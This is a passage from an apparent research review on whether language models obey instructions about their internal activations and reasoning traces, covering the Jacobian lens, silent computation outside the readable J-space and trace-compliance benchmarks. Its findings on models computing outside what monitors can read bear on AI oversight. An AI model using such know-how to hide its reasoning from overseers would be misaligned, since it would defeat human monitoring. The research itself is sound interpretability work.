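The logit lens, which Brauer and colleagues used on filler tokens, is the Jacobian lens calculation without J(ℓ). It assumes that every layer uses the same format as the final layer, which is roughly true only near the end of the network. On one factual question, the logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in layers where the Jacobian lens gave readable words.

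Even the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the network. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, it often gives words related to the task, and in the last few layers it gives the next token. It has only one vector per token, so it can show a concept that takes several tokens only in pieces.

### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activations that the lens can describe the J-space. It consists of all vectors made by adding positive amounts of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25. Without this limit, the definition would exclude very little, because there are more lens vectors than dimensions in the activations. The J-space part of an activation is the J-space vector closest to it, and it never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

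This part is small, but it affects the model's answers. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Similar swaps on 50 questions changed the answer as predicted in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for Haiku 4.5. The lens therefore often finds a representation that the network uses.

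The term "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a neuroscience theory that information in the brain becomes conscious when many separate processes can use it at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function in language models, but they take no position on whether models have experiences.

### Oranges, then nine, then seven

Gurnee and colleagues used almost the same copying task as Lindsey. They told Sonnet 4.5 to write "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits, and applied the lens at the token "ook" in "crookedly". "Orange" was the top word across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared too. Some intermediate layers gave words for the task itself, such as "imagine", "thoughts" and "focused". In the last layers the top word was "edly", which completes "crookedly".

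In another run, the model was told to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same token, the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven" in deeper layers, and finally "edly" again. The intermediate result appeared before the answer within one forward pass, at a token that had nothing to do with arithmetic.

This doesn't quite show that the network did the calculation at "ook". The expression was already in the prompt, so the network could have computed 9 and 7 while processing it. Attention heads could then have copied them to "ook" at different layers.

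A plain calculation gives better evidence that the order of appearance reflects the order of computation. Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last token of the prompt, 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, 42 followed slightly deeper in the network, and 49 came only in the last layers. Copying activations between runs confirmed that each number affected the answer at the depth where it topped the list.

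The model's capacity for silent work seems limited. When told to think about two concepts at once, it could represent both, even at the same token. But it had difficulty doing a multi-step calculation while keeping another concept active.

Writing out intermediate steps seems to ease this limit. Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space contents from Sonnet 4.5 at each token while it worked on GSM8K word problems. This hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They suggest that the written steps hold intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

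### Silent counting

A third task was to count the characters in each line of a passage without writing the count. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens at the end of a 40-character line. It gave "lines", "sentence" and "length" in the early layers, and "forty" in intermediate layers, along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". The model seems to have had an estimate centred on the right number.

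A further experiment with 11 passages suggests that the instruction was not what made the model count. The researchers gave Claude the same passages with three different tasks: continue the text with lines of the same width, say how many characters a line has, or give the first letter of that number. The table shows the results for a line that the model estimated to be 46 characters long.

| Task | Number words in the lens | Normal answer | After swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties |
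|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line at about the right place | No change |
| State the count | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The network has to track the line's length to break it in the right place, so it must have had this information in all three tasks, even though the lens found no trace of it in the first. Asking about the count brought the number into the J-space, where the model could report it or use it for something else. The instruction to count silently may also have brought in a count the network was already keeping.

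If a model is told "don't calculate" and the answer disappears from the lens's readout, the network could still be computing it outside the J-space. This is a particular problem with small numbers. Swapping one number word's lens vector for another's often failed to change the model's answers, and Gurnee and colleagues say the model may handle small integers outside the J-space or represent them in a form the lens doesn't capture.

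### "Think about it", "ignore it" and "don't think about it"

Gurnee and colleagues then compared instructions over many trials. In one task the target was an example of a category, such as a citrus fruit, and in another it was a mathematical expression. They counted a trial as positive if the target ranked first in the lens's list at any layer and any token of the copied sentence. Almost no trials were positive without an instruction about the target, but a substantial share were positive when the model was told to think about it. This share was higher in larger models.

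The experiments used five to eight phrasings of each instruction in case the exact wording affected the result. They also included prompts that mentioned the target without saying what to do about it. The results for the category and arithmetic tasks follow.

| What the prompt said about the target | Example | How often the target appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | Almost never |
| Ignore it | "X is irrelevant to this task" | Sometimes, but much less often than after a bare mention |
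| A bare mention | X named, with no instruction | In most trials |
| Don't think about it | "whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as after a bare mention |
| Think about it | "concentrate on X while you write" | Slightly more often than after a bare mention |

Naming the target thus had nearly as much effect as telling the model to think about it. Telling the model not to think about the target had about the same effect as naming it with no further instruction. Only the "ignore" phrasings clearly reduced the target's presence in every model, though not to zero.

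The arithmetic result could help show whether an instruction can stop a calculation. Suppose the bare mention consisted of the expression, as in the other prompts, and the target was its value. The network would then have evaluated the expression in most trials without being asked. Kudo and colleagues found only weak evidence that models work out sums they don't need, so this would be stronger evidence. The phrase "irrelevant to this task" would also have made the answer appear less often, which is close to the intended effect of "don't calculate". But the experiments on line length are a reason for caution, since the value may have been absent only from the J-space.

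Character counting gave a different pattern under each instruction. The researchers measured the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true line width. In Opus 4.5, this share ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the wording of the prompt. Some prompts used a direct instruction to count the characters, while others used less direct wording about working out the column number. The researchers suspect that this task is harder both to do and to specify.

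### Forbidden concepts that come back

Psychologists have found that people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one more often than people who receive no instruction. Gurnee and colleagues compare their results to this finding. In the models, mentioning the concept is enough to explain the similarity, because a prompt can't forbid a concept without naming or describing it. In steering experiments, Stolfo and colleagues similarly found that the direction for "do not use the word w" made w more likely.

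In a separate experiment on what else appears when suppression fails, Gurnee and colleagues told a model either to think or not to think about each of 40 concepts (30 famous names and 10 common nouns) while copying a sentence. They compared the finished chat model with its base version, which had only been through pre-training. Both versions copied the sentence perfectly every time. In nearly every trial, the concept reached the lens's top five words at some token, regardless of the instruction or the version.

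The two versions differed in the other words that appeared. When the instruction was not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge, the chat model's readout included "bridge" and also "damn". Across the 40 concepts, the share of trials in which such words reached the top five was:

| Word in the lens | Chat model, told not to think | Base model, told not to think | Either model, told to think |
|---|---|---|---|
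| A word beginning with "fail" | 93% | 17% | 0% |
| "damn" | 82% | 30% | 0% |

Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as a sign that the chat model monitors its own thinking and registers the failure. But they have not shown that the failure, rather than the instruction alone, causes these words to appear. In ordinary writing, someone who tries not to think of something usually fails, so a model could associate the instruction with failure without detecting anything in its own activations. The much lower rates in the base model mean that later training strengthened the association, but they don't show which explanation is right.

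A forbidden concept might also have to stay active because the model needs some record of which word to keep out of its reply. In one example task, the model needed J-space representations in the earlier layers to avoid mentioning a concept, but not to name it, which depended on representations in the later layers. An instruction not to mention a concept may therefore work partly because the concept stays active.

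### Is this control, or only priming?

The main objection to these experiments is that any word in a prompt makes related words more active, a process called priming. "Aquariums" could then be active while the model writes about a coffee shop even if the instruction had no effect.

Much of the evidence fits this objection. Mentioning a concept has nearly as much effect as telling the model to think about it, and related words can appear without any instruction. In another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, "whale", "fish" and "submarine" appeared in the lens when a model had read only the word "shark" in a list. So if a prompt mentions citrus fruits and "orange" appears in the lens, that is weak evidence that the model is deliberately imagining an orange.

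But priming by the mentioned word can't explain the effect of "ignore", because those prompts also contained the target, yet made it appear much less often than a bare mention did. The gap Lindsey found is also hard to explain by priming, because both versions of each prompt named the same word, and the gap shrank when the sentence was about someone else's thoughts.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues did not name the target concept. Before a short passage, they asked the model either for the next word or for that word's part of speech. The next word had to be an adjective, and the model supplied one when asked for the word. But "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions as the model read the passage, and only when the question was about part of speech. They found the same pattern for tense, British or American spelling, level of formality, grammatical number and tone.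 The model had to work out the right part of speech from the passage, because the question might prime the names of several but would not single out the correct one.

So the meaning of an instruction affects which concepts are active, beyond the effect of the words it contains. The size of this effect is harder to judge, partly because the two studies measured different things. Lindsey averaged the strength of a concept over the whole sentence. Gurnee and colleagues recorded whether the concept ever came first in the list, so an instruction that brought it there at one token scored the same as one that kept it there throughout.

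A command to concentrate on a concept could well differ from a bare mention in how long the concept stays active, because new text tends to displace old concepts. When a list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the lens within a few words. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any point. A mention of citrus fruits might fade just as quickly during a sentence about a painting, while a command to concentrate on them might keep them active to the end. We can't tell from the rates that Gurnee and colleagues report whether this happens.

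### Is the model just preparing to say the word?

Another possibility is that a model told to think about aquariums is getting ready to write about them. This problem also affects earlier work by Ji-An and colleagues, which Lindsey describes. They gave models examples of text labeled according to the models' activations along a chosen direction. The models learned from these examples to report where their activations lay along that direction and to shift them.

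Lindsey objects that the prompt in effect told the models to write text similar in meaning to the examples with positive labels. The shift in activations could be a by-product of preparing to write such text, even when the researchers replaced the model's output with their own text. Lindsey acknowledges a similar weakness in the aquarium experiment, where telling the model not to write anything else reduces the problem but may not remove it.

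The Jacobian lens can't rule out this explanation either, since it finds activations by their tendency to make the model write particular words, now or later. In Opus 4 and 4.1, the target faded by the last layer, so the model probably wasn't about to write it next, but might still have been preparing to mention it later. This explanation applies less to "nine" in the evaluation of 3² − 2, because a model preparing to give the answer would only have to write "seven".

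### How much of the network does the instruction change?

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether telling a model to imagine something changes how it represents the text in front of it or only adds a concept alongside that representation. They told a model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python, and compared its activations with those for real Python code. If the instruction changed the representation of the code itself, the activations should have become more like those for real Python, both inside and outside the J-space. They ran similar tests in which the model had to imagine a present-tense sentence in the past tense, a noun as a verb, or a lowercase word in capitals.

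They conclude that such instructions change the J-space but can't alter the model's other representations of the text. The heading of their appendix makes a weaker claim, that the J-space changes more than other representations do. If they are right, the model would still process the code as JavaScript, with "Python" active as an additional concept. These tests didn't include an instruction to stop a calculation, so they don't show whether such an instruction would also change only the J-space.

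The same study partly supports Lindsey's idea that attention heads carry the concept to the copied sentence. Gurnee and colleagues identified a small group of heads, 1% of those in the relevant layers, that were especially good at moving J-space contents from one token to another. They switched these heads off while the model read ordinary text. In the most affected layers, 67% of the lens's top 25 words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. These heads affect what is active in the J-space much more than what the model writes next.

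But Gurnee and colleagues have not identified what determines which concepts enter the J-space, the part of Lindsey's proposal that would distinguish "think" from "don't think". Switching off the same heads during the copying task would be a useful next step. If the gap between the two instructions disappeared, the heads would be part of the mechanism.

The two studies aren't independent, since Lindsey supervised the work on the Jacobian lens. Other researchers also can't check the results directly on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish the models' weights. But Gurnee and colleagues have released their code and the prompts from their main experiments, and the website Neuronpedia hosts a version of the lens for open models. Outside teams can therefore repeat the copying experiments on those models, and could add "don't calculate" to the instructions.

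## Do reasoning models obey instructions about how to reason?

Instructions about a reasoning trace are easier to test than instructions about activations, because the trace is text. If a user tells a model to reason in French, a program can check whether the trace is in French. In tests from 2025, open reasoning models failed to follow most instructions about their traces, but followed the same instructions much more often when they applied to replies.

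### Six rules for the trace

Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, collected 300 questions, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They paired each question with one of six instructions about the trace:

- reason only in a given language, such as French, Hindi or English
- stay under a word limit
- end with an exact phrase, such as "THIS REASONING WAS PRODUCED BY AI"
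- put the reasoning in JSON format
- write only in capital letters
- use no commas

The score is how often the model follows the rule, whether or not its answer is right. Simple programs checked compliance with five of the rules, and a language-identification tool checked the first.

For comparison, the team ran the same questions with a prompt that told the model to write out its reasoning in the reply and follow the same rule there. The two versions differed only in where the model was asked to reason.

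On average, the six open models followed the rule in 57.3% of replies but only 15.6% of traces. The best model, a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, followed it in 78.7% of replies and 25.0% of traces. None of the models produced a trace in JSON or in capital letters, though OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B followed the JSON instruction in 75% of its replies.

Some of the compliance in traces was probably accidental. Of the 52 language instructions, 14 were to reason in English, so a model that always reasons in English would satisfy 27% of them. The word limits were also loose enough that about a fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's ordinary traces would meet them. A model unaffected by the instructions could therefore score about 8% overall, more than half the average score.

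The instruction to reason in a particular language was the only one that some models clearly followed. All six scored at least 27% on it, and DeepSeek-R1 had a perfect score. A prompt can therefore change how a whole reasoning trace is written. Training text contains plenty of ordinary reasoning in Chinese or French but hardly any in capitals or JSON, which may be why this instruction is easier to follow.

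Kwon and colleagues left out closed models such as Claude because users couldn't get these models' full traces in October 2025. No comparable scores have been found for models released in the second half of 2026. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, a 2026 evaluation, also found that models follow instructions less well in their traces than in their replies.

### Why do models ignore instructions they have read?

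One of DeepSeek-R1's traces shows that a model can repeat an instruction while breaking it. The model was asked for 10 + 5 and told to use fewer than five words when reasoning. Its trace began, "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words." That sentence already exceeded the limit, and the trace continued. The reply was "15".

Kwon and colleagues tested the possibility that models don't know which text the instruction is about, since "reasoning trace" is a label that people apply to part of the output. When they named the markers that open and close the trace and told three models to keep their reasoning between them, compliance did not change significantly.

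They suspect that training is the cause. Developers improve reasoning largely by rewarding correct final answers and give little attention to the text that leads to them. This encourages a model to reach the right answer much more than to follow instructions about its reasoning, such as avoiding commas.

When a trace broke the rule, the team told the model so, showed it its previous output and asked the question again. Compliance rose by an average of 16.6 percentage points but stayed below 45% in every model. The gain was largest for the word limit, but second traces tended to be shorter anyway because the models were partly reviewing earlier work. The feedback may therefore have improved obedience by less than the measured gain.

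Models also complied less on the question sets they found harder. Across the five sets, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its trace compliance averaged 0.784. Harder problems also lead to longer traces, which offer more chances to break a rule. Adjusting for length left the correlation positive but reduced it from 0.387 to 0.101 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.863 to 0.335 for Qwen3-235B. With only five data points per model, these adjusted figures are weak evidence that difficulty itself matters.

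### Reasoning can also make the reply less obedient

Users who don't care about the trace still want the reply to follow instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether replies do so with MathIF, a benchmark of 420 prompts. Each prompt combines a mathematics problem with one, two or three rules for the answer, such as a maximum length, a required keyword or a fixed closing phrase. A reply passes only if it obeys every rule in its prompt.

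The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, passed 50.71% of the time. Size alone did not determine the results, since Qwen3-4B passed slightly more often than a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters.

Adding rules to the prompts also lowered accuracy in mathematics for 21 of the 23 models. The drop was small for Qwen3-32B, from 72.62% to 70.00%, but accuracy fell from 52.86% to 31.67% for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters.

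Fu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between intelligence and obedience. In four models they examined closely, replies that were both correct and obedient were rarer than replies that were only one or the other. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because those models solved at most about half the problems and obeyed all the rules less than 30% of the time. Few replies would be both correct and obedient even if the two were unrelated.

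Their training experiments provide better evidence. After they trained Qwen2.5-7B on long worked solutions from a stronger model, its average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.59% to 23.10%, but its pass rate on MathIF fell from 15.95% to 7.86%. Training it with rewards for correct answers raised the mathematics score to 28.39% and lowered the pass rate to 10.48%. In other models the pass rate fell by only a point or two, but it started below 11% and so had less room to fall.

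Li and colleagues tested 15 models and found that step-by-step reasoning usually lowers compliance on IFEval. They also found lower scores with reasoning on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions with rules that depend on each other. But the effect was small in the strongest models. On IFEval, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without its thinking mode and 90.2% with it, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2% and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, scored 83.3%.

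Reasoning also made models better at producing valid JSON and at meeting odd requirements about words, such as using the letter q six times. These rules benefit from planning, whereas a ban on commas mainly requires the model to keep applying the rule as it writes.

### Distance or attention?

Fu and colleagues suggest that models follow instructions less well after a long trace because it puts too much text between the instruction and the reply. In three models, replies after longer traces followed fewer rules. Harder problems lead to longer traces and could explain this result, so the team also lengthened traces artificially. Each time a small DeepSeek model was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Compliance fell steadily as they did this more often.

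The researchers then used training to change output length, cutting off outputs that exceeded a token limit and giving them no reward. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the same model passed 19.05% of MathIF prompts and scored 28.73% on mathematics. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, it passed 14.29% and scored 39.82%. The gap in MathIF passes is only 20 prompts out of 420, but it fits the other results.

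Finally, they repeated the rules at the end of the trace, just before the reply. Qwen3-32B's pass rate rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, while its accuracy on the problems fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B obeyed the rules hardly more often, and its accuracy fell from 51.90% to 30.00%. The second copy also gives the rules more emphasis, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of distance. Putting the second copy next to the first would have shown how much of the gain came from repetition alone.

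Li and colleagues instead blame the drop in attention to the words that state a rule. They marked these words in each prompt and measured how much attention the model paid to them while writing its reply:

α = (1/|C|) · Σ aⱼ

C is the set of tokens that state the rules, and aⱼ is the attention to token j, averaged over a layer's heads. They calculated this at each step of the reply and compared runs with and without reasoning.

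Some drop in attention to the rules is almost inevitable. Attention weights add up to 1 over all the text the model can use, so a long chain of thought leaves less for everything before it. A more informative finding is that, in a small Qwen model, attention to the rules fell further in cases where reasoning made the reply less obedient. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether raising attention to the rules would restore obedience.

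The two explanations are compatible, since distance could matter because it weakens attention. But Li and colleagues found no meaningful link between reasoning length and compliance. Many of their models were ordinary chat models told to think step by step, which usually write much less than reasoning models. Length may matter only once a trace runs to thousands of tokens.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) found that in five sizes of Qwen3, the passage most relevant to the instruction usually came in the first third of the reasoning trace. This is consistent with the model noting the instruction early, then writing a lot about the problem before it replies. However, the study measured relevance with a model built for web search, which can't tell whether a passage applies the instruction or only mentions it.

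If reasoning hurts some replies and helps others, a system could use it only when it is likely to help. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model to predict when that would be. On IFEval, this recovered only about two-thirds of the drop in Llama-3-8B's score from always reasoning step by step.

### Asking for shorter reasoning

Users more often want a model to reason less than to avoid commas in its reasoning. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard prompt with two prompts for shorter answers on 14 basic tasks, such as adding, sorting or averaging a list of numbers. These two prompts were "Provide only the final answer directly without explanation" and "Answer in minimal tokens. No explanation."

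| Model | Standard prompt | "Only the final answer" | "Minimal tokens" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.23%, 6,066 tokens | 70.85%, 3,457 tokens | 68.34%, 2,235 tokens |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 70.16%, 3,172 tokens | 68.92%, 2,145 tokens | 66.78%, 1,523 tokens |
| Phi-4 | 78.92%, 379 tokens | 78.15%, 287 tokens | 77.48%, 235 tokens |

Phi-4-reasoning is a version of Microsoft's Phi-4 trained further to write long chains of thought. The strictest prompt shortened its output by 63% and lowered its accuracy by about four percentage points. It still wrote more than nine times as much as Phi-4 did under the same prompt, and was less accurate than Phi-4.

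The instruction "Provide only the final answer directly without explanation" shortened Phi-4-reasoning's output by about 2,600 tokens. Phi-4's entire output averaged only 379 tokens, so most of the text that Phi-4-reasoning omitted was probably in its trace. An instruction can therefore affect the trace even if its wording seems to concern only the reply. The effect on length was also much larger than the low scores in *ReasonIF* would suggest. A pass-or-fail test records no change if a trace becomes much shorter but still exceeds a strict word limit.

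The loss of accuracy was small partly because much of the reasoning was unnecessary. On one division problem, Phi-4 got the right answer in 47 tokens, while Phi-4-reasoning took 1,456 to reach the same answer and checked it three times. When the researchers labelled long traces by hand, repeated checking was the main pattern in 41% of those from Phi-4-reasoning, and useful intermediate steps in 16%. On harder problems, shorter reasoning can reduce accuracy more, as the drop in mathematics scores under the 1,000-token training limit suggests.

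Srivastava and colleagues also tried a hard cap of 1,024 tokens. The cap was a software setting that stopped the output, and the models received no instruction about it, so the results don't show whether they obey requests for brevity. Phi-4-reasoning's output averaged 1,013.5 tokens under the cap, and its accuracy fell from 72.23% to 53.48%. Many of its outputs must have been cut off before the model had finished. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell further, from 86.52% to 35.18%.

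A request to be brief therefore harms accuracy much less than a cap, because the model can leave out some checks and still finish. Under the strictest prompt, Phi-4-reasoning used about twice as many tokens as the cap allowed, but its accuracy was 15 percentage points higher than with the cap.

### What the off switch turns off

Some models, called hybrids, can answer with or without a thinking stage. According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), developers typically build the switch between the two modes by adding a control marker to the prompt and training the model to respond to it. In such models, the marker that turns thinking off is a kind of instruction, and how reliably the model follows it depends on the training.

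On problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 11,394 tokens with thinking on and got 63% right. With thinking off, it wrote 4,062 tokens and got 24% right. Both length and accuracy fell sharply, but the model still wrote far more than a competition answer needs. The paper concludes that hybrid models only partly suppress their reasoning, and recommends training them on more examples without thinking.

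Lei and colleagues checked whether the remaining text is reasoning. They had another model, GPT-5.5, read what six models wrote before their answers and decide whether it contained an explicit inference step, such as a calculation or a comparison. Five people labelled a sample of the same texts and agreed with GPT-5.5 an average of 98.8% of the time. The table shows how many replies contained such a step when the models' thinking was off or at its lowest setting.

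| Type of question | No further instruction | "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.69% | 62.00% |

On open-ended problems, the switch alone removed almost no visible reasoning. The plain-language instruction removed more than a third of what remained, but it also lowered accuracy, as it had in the answer-only tests.

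With thinking switched off, adding "Think step by step" to the prompt led most of the models to write out their reasoning again, even on many yes-or-no questions. GPT-5.4 was the main exception and still gave mostly answers without reasoning to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

The form of a question affected how often the model gave a bare answer, even when the content stayed the same. Lei and colleagues put numerical questions in three forms. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer to 62.5% of the yes-or-no versions, 10.5% of the multiple-choice versions and none of the open versions.

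### Effort settings compared with prompts

Some developers also offer an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high, that controls how much a model reasons before it replies. Srivastava and colleagues tested these levels on their basic mathematics tasks. The token counts in the table are averages per problem.

| GPT-5 effort setting | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 84% | 158 |
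| Low | 96% | 19 |
| Medium | 97% | 21 |
| High | 97% | 24 |

GPT-5 wrote the most at the minimal effort setting, which seems odd. The counts probably cover only the visible reply, since the same paper elsewhere reports an average of 992 tokens per problem for GPT-5 on these tasks. If so, GPT-5 had little hidden reasoning to rely on at minimal effort and did some of its reasoning in the reply, much as hybrid models do with thinking off.

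Raising the effort from low to high made almost no difference to accuracy. GPT-5 gained one point, and OpenAI's o3 scored 97% at every level. The tasks were too easy to show how much extra effort can improve accuracy, because the models already scored close to the maximum at low effort.

The best available comparison between a prompt and an effort setting comes from o3-mini. Its accuracy was 93% at low, medium and high effort, and its output ranged from 340 to 368 tokens. With the "minimal tokens" prompt, its output fell to 195 tokens and its accuracy to 89.9%, so the prompt affected both more than the setting did. But these counts also seem to leave out hidden reasoning, which the effort setting is meant to control. The prompt may have shortened the hidden reasoning, or it may only have removed written steps in the reply that were helping the model. Determining which happened would require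 the full reasoning trace, or at least its length.

### Training models to follow instructions in the trace

If models ignore instructions about their reasoning traces because training never rewarded compliance, further training should help. Kwon and colleagues tested this by rewriting GPT-OSS-20B's own traces to obey the instructions and fine-tuning the model on them. After 238 examples, compliance rose from 11% to 27% and accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. Another 715 examples raised compliance to 44% but lowered accuracy to 68%.

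Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, achieved much higher compliance by correcting only a few words of each trace. The model starts to reason, and an editor, either a program or GPT-5, finds the first place where the trace breaks the instruction and replaces just enough text to fix it. The model continues from the corrected text until it breaks the instruction again or finishes. They then train the model to produce the corrections, which average fewer than two tokens each.

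In one example, the instruction is to reason in Chinese and answer in English. The model begins in English, so the editor replaces its first words with Chinese ones until the model continues in Chinese by itself. The model then gives its final answer in Chinese as well, so the editor changes the answer to English.

The team compared several ways to train Qwen3-32B. The second column below gives results on the six *ReasonIF* instructions, which the training covered. The third gives results on instructions the model had not trained on, such as comparing two approaches before choosing one. The last column gives accuracy on olympiad-level mathematics with no instruction about reasoning.

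| Training | Compliance, familiar instructions | Compliance, new instructions | Olympiad accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Whole edited traces | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| Whole responses by GPT-5 | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| Rewards for compliance | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Corrections only, fixed set | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Corrections only, renewed during training | 97% | 34% | 59% |

The second and fifth rows use the same edited traces. Compliance reached 40% when the model learned to imitate all the text and 87% when it learned only the corrections. Most of the text was the model's own writing, so imitating all of it put little emphasis on the corrections.

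Training models to imitate GPT-5's responses worked well for compliance but badly for mathematics, which Yakovleva and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between GPT-5's way of reasoning and the model's own. Training with rewards worked better for mathematics, but it can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows at least occasionally. For example, Qwen3-32B never reasoned in JSON before or after training with rewards.

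The method that worked best on familiar instructions reached only 34% on new ones, so much of what the model learned was specific to the six rules. The fixed set of corrections transferred better, possibly because it kept the full range of the model's original mistakes, while the renewed corrections came to focus on the last few violations of the six rules. Heo and colleagues found a similar limit on transfer in activations, where probes could predict compliance for familiar types of instruction but not for unfamiliar ones.

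Most of these rules affect only how a trace looks. A model can avoid commas and still solve the problem the same way, and a trace that follows the rules may still not reflect what produced the answer. To test an instruction about method, Yakovleva and colleagues trained the model to draft a reply, check the draft against a rule from the prompt and revise it if necessary. The prompt rules came from IFEval and included bans on certain words and limits on capital letters.

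Before training, the model never completed this procedure when told to. After training, it did so in 92% of responses. For prompts with a single rule of a type used in training, the original model obeyed the rule in 85% of replies, and the trained model obeyed it in 96% when it used the procedure. For other types of rule, accuracy fell from 93% to 91%, which could be chance.

The model had learned to review its drafts when told to, but its reviews usually missed the mistakes. Of 631 first drafts that broke a rule, it noticed and revised only 18%, and 62% of those revisions fixed the problem.

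## Can a model be told to ignore what it knows or has read?

Some instructions ask a model to ignore something, such as all events after a certain date, a sentence in a document or a job applicant's race. Such an instruction can only affect whether the model uses the information, because a prompt can't delete it. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no prompt changes them. A sentence in the prompt remains among the tokens that the model can attend to.

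To find out whether a model ignores information when told to, researchers need to know how it would have answered without that information. If the information is a useless sentence in an arithmetic problem, they can remove it. This is much harder with a fact stored in the model's weights, because they have to find questions about events the model has never read about.

### Pretending that it is 2018

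Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three chat models (DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o) to answer as if their knowledge ended on an earlier date. They wrote three sets of questions:

- 675 about facts that have since changed, such as who is president of the United States
- 303 about words that are new or have gained a new meaning, such as "TikTok", which in 2010 would have suggested the sound of a clock
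- 689 about outcomes that a later event altered, such as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, which the pandemic moved from 2020 to 2021

The models switched to the older answer on about 82.5% of the factual questions but on only 19.2% of the altered outcomes. The rate for word meanings was 70.0%, but a definition counted as a success if the instruction moved it at all closer to the old meaning, and a random change of wording would do that about half the time.

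A model can handle many of the factual questions by comparing dates. If its knowledge is supposed to end in 2022, it can reject Donald Trump as the current president because his second term began in 2025. Comparing dates doesn't help with the year of the Tokyo Olympics when the cutoff is 2018, because 2020 and 2021 both come later. The model has to recognise that the Games were held in 2021 because of the pandemic, which the question doesn't mention, and then work out when they would have taken place without it. Otherwise it will probably give the year its training texts associate with the Tokyo Olympics, and that answer can depend on the pandemic even if the model never mentions it.

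The same problem affects financial forecasts. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that training data often contain both a news story and later articles about how the market reacted. A model can therefore learn that a company's share price rose sharply after it announced a loan. When asked to predict the price from the announcement alone, the model may recall that rise instead of inferring it from the announcement.

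Reasoning models did much better on the altered outcomes. With one version of the instruction, DeepSeek-R1 gave the older answer 72.3% of the time and OpenAI's o3 47.8%, compared with 15.2% for DeepSeek-V3 and 14.4% for GPT-4o. This makes sense if the difficulty is working out what follows from the cutoff. In a reasoning trace, the model can state that the Summer Olympics take place every four years and count forward from 2016.

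### What the model writes before it answers

Written steps don't always help, though. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared three prompts on the same sets of questions. One gave only the cutoff instruction, another added "Let's think step by step", and the last made the model restate its cutoff in one short sentence before it answered. The table shows how often the cutoff changed the model's answer on altered outcomes.

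| Model | Cutoff instruction only | With "think step by step" | With the cutoff restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.7% | 28.6% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.4% | 41.6% | 65.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.3% | 67.4% | 77.6% |

Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff, so their figures for GPT-4o are much higher than those in the earlier study, and the two studies aren't comparable. GPT-4o showed the same pattern on a stricter measure, which required the right answer for the cutoff date and not just a different answer.

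Asai and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning led the models to bring up facts from after the cutoff, which then shifted their answers back toward what really happened. If so, the instruction to reason made the results worse because of the text the models wrote in response. The one reasoning model in the table, GPT-OSS-120B, was hardly affected, perhaps because it already reasons before every reply.

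Asai and colleagues say that restating the cutoff helps because the model turns an outside instruction into a statement about itself. A simpler explanation is that the restatement puts a second copy of the instruction just before the answer. Fu and colleagues found that repeating the rules at the end of a reasoning trace made one model's replies follow them much more closely. Asai and colleagues could test this explanation by repeating the cutoff at the end of the user's message, without having the model restate it.

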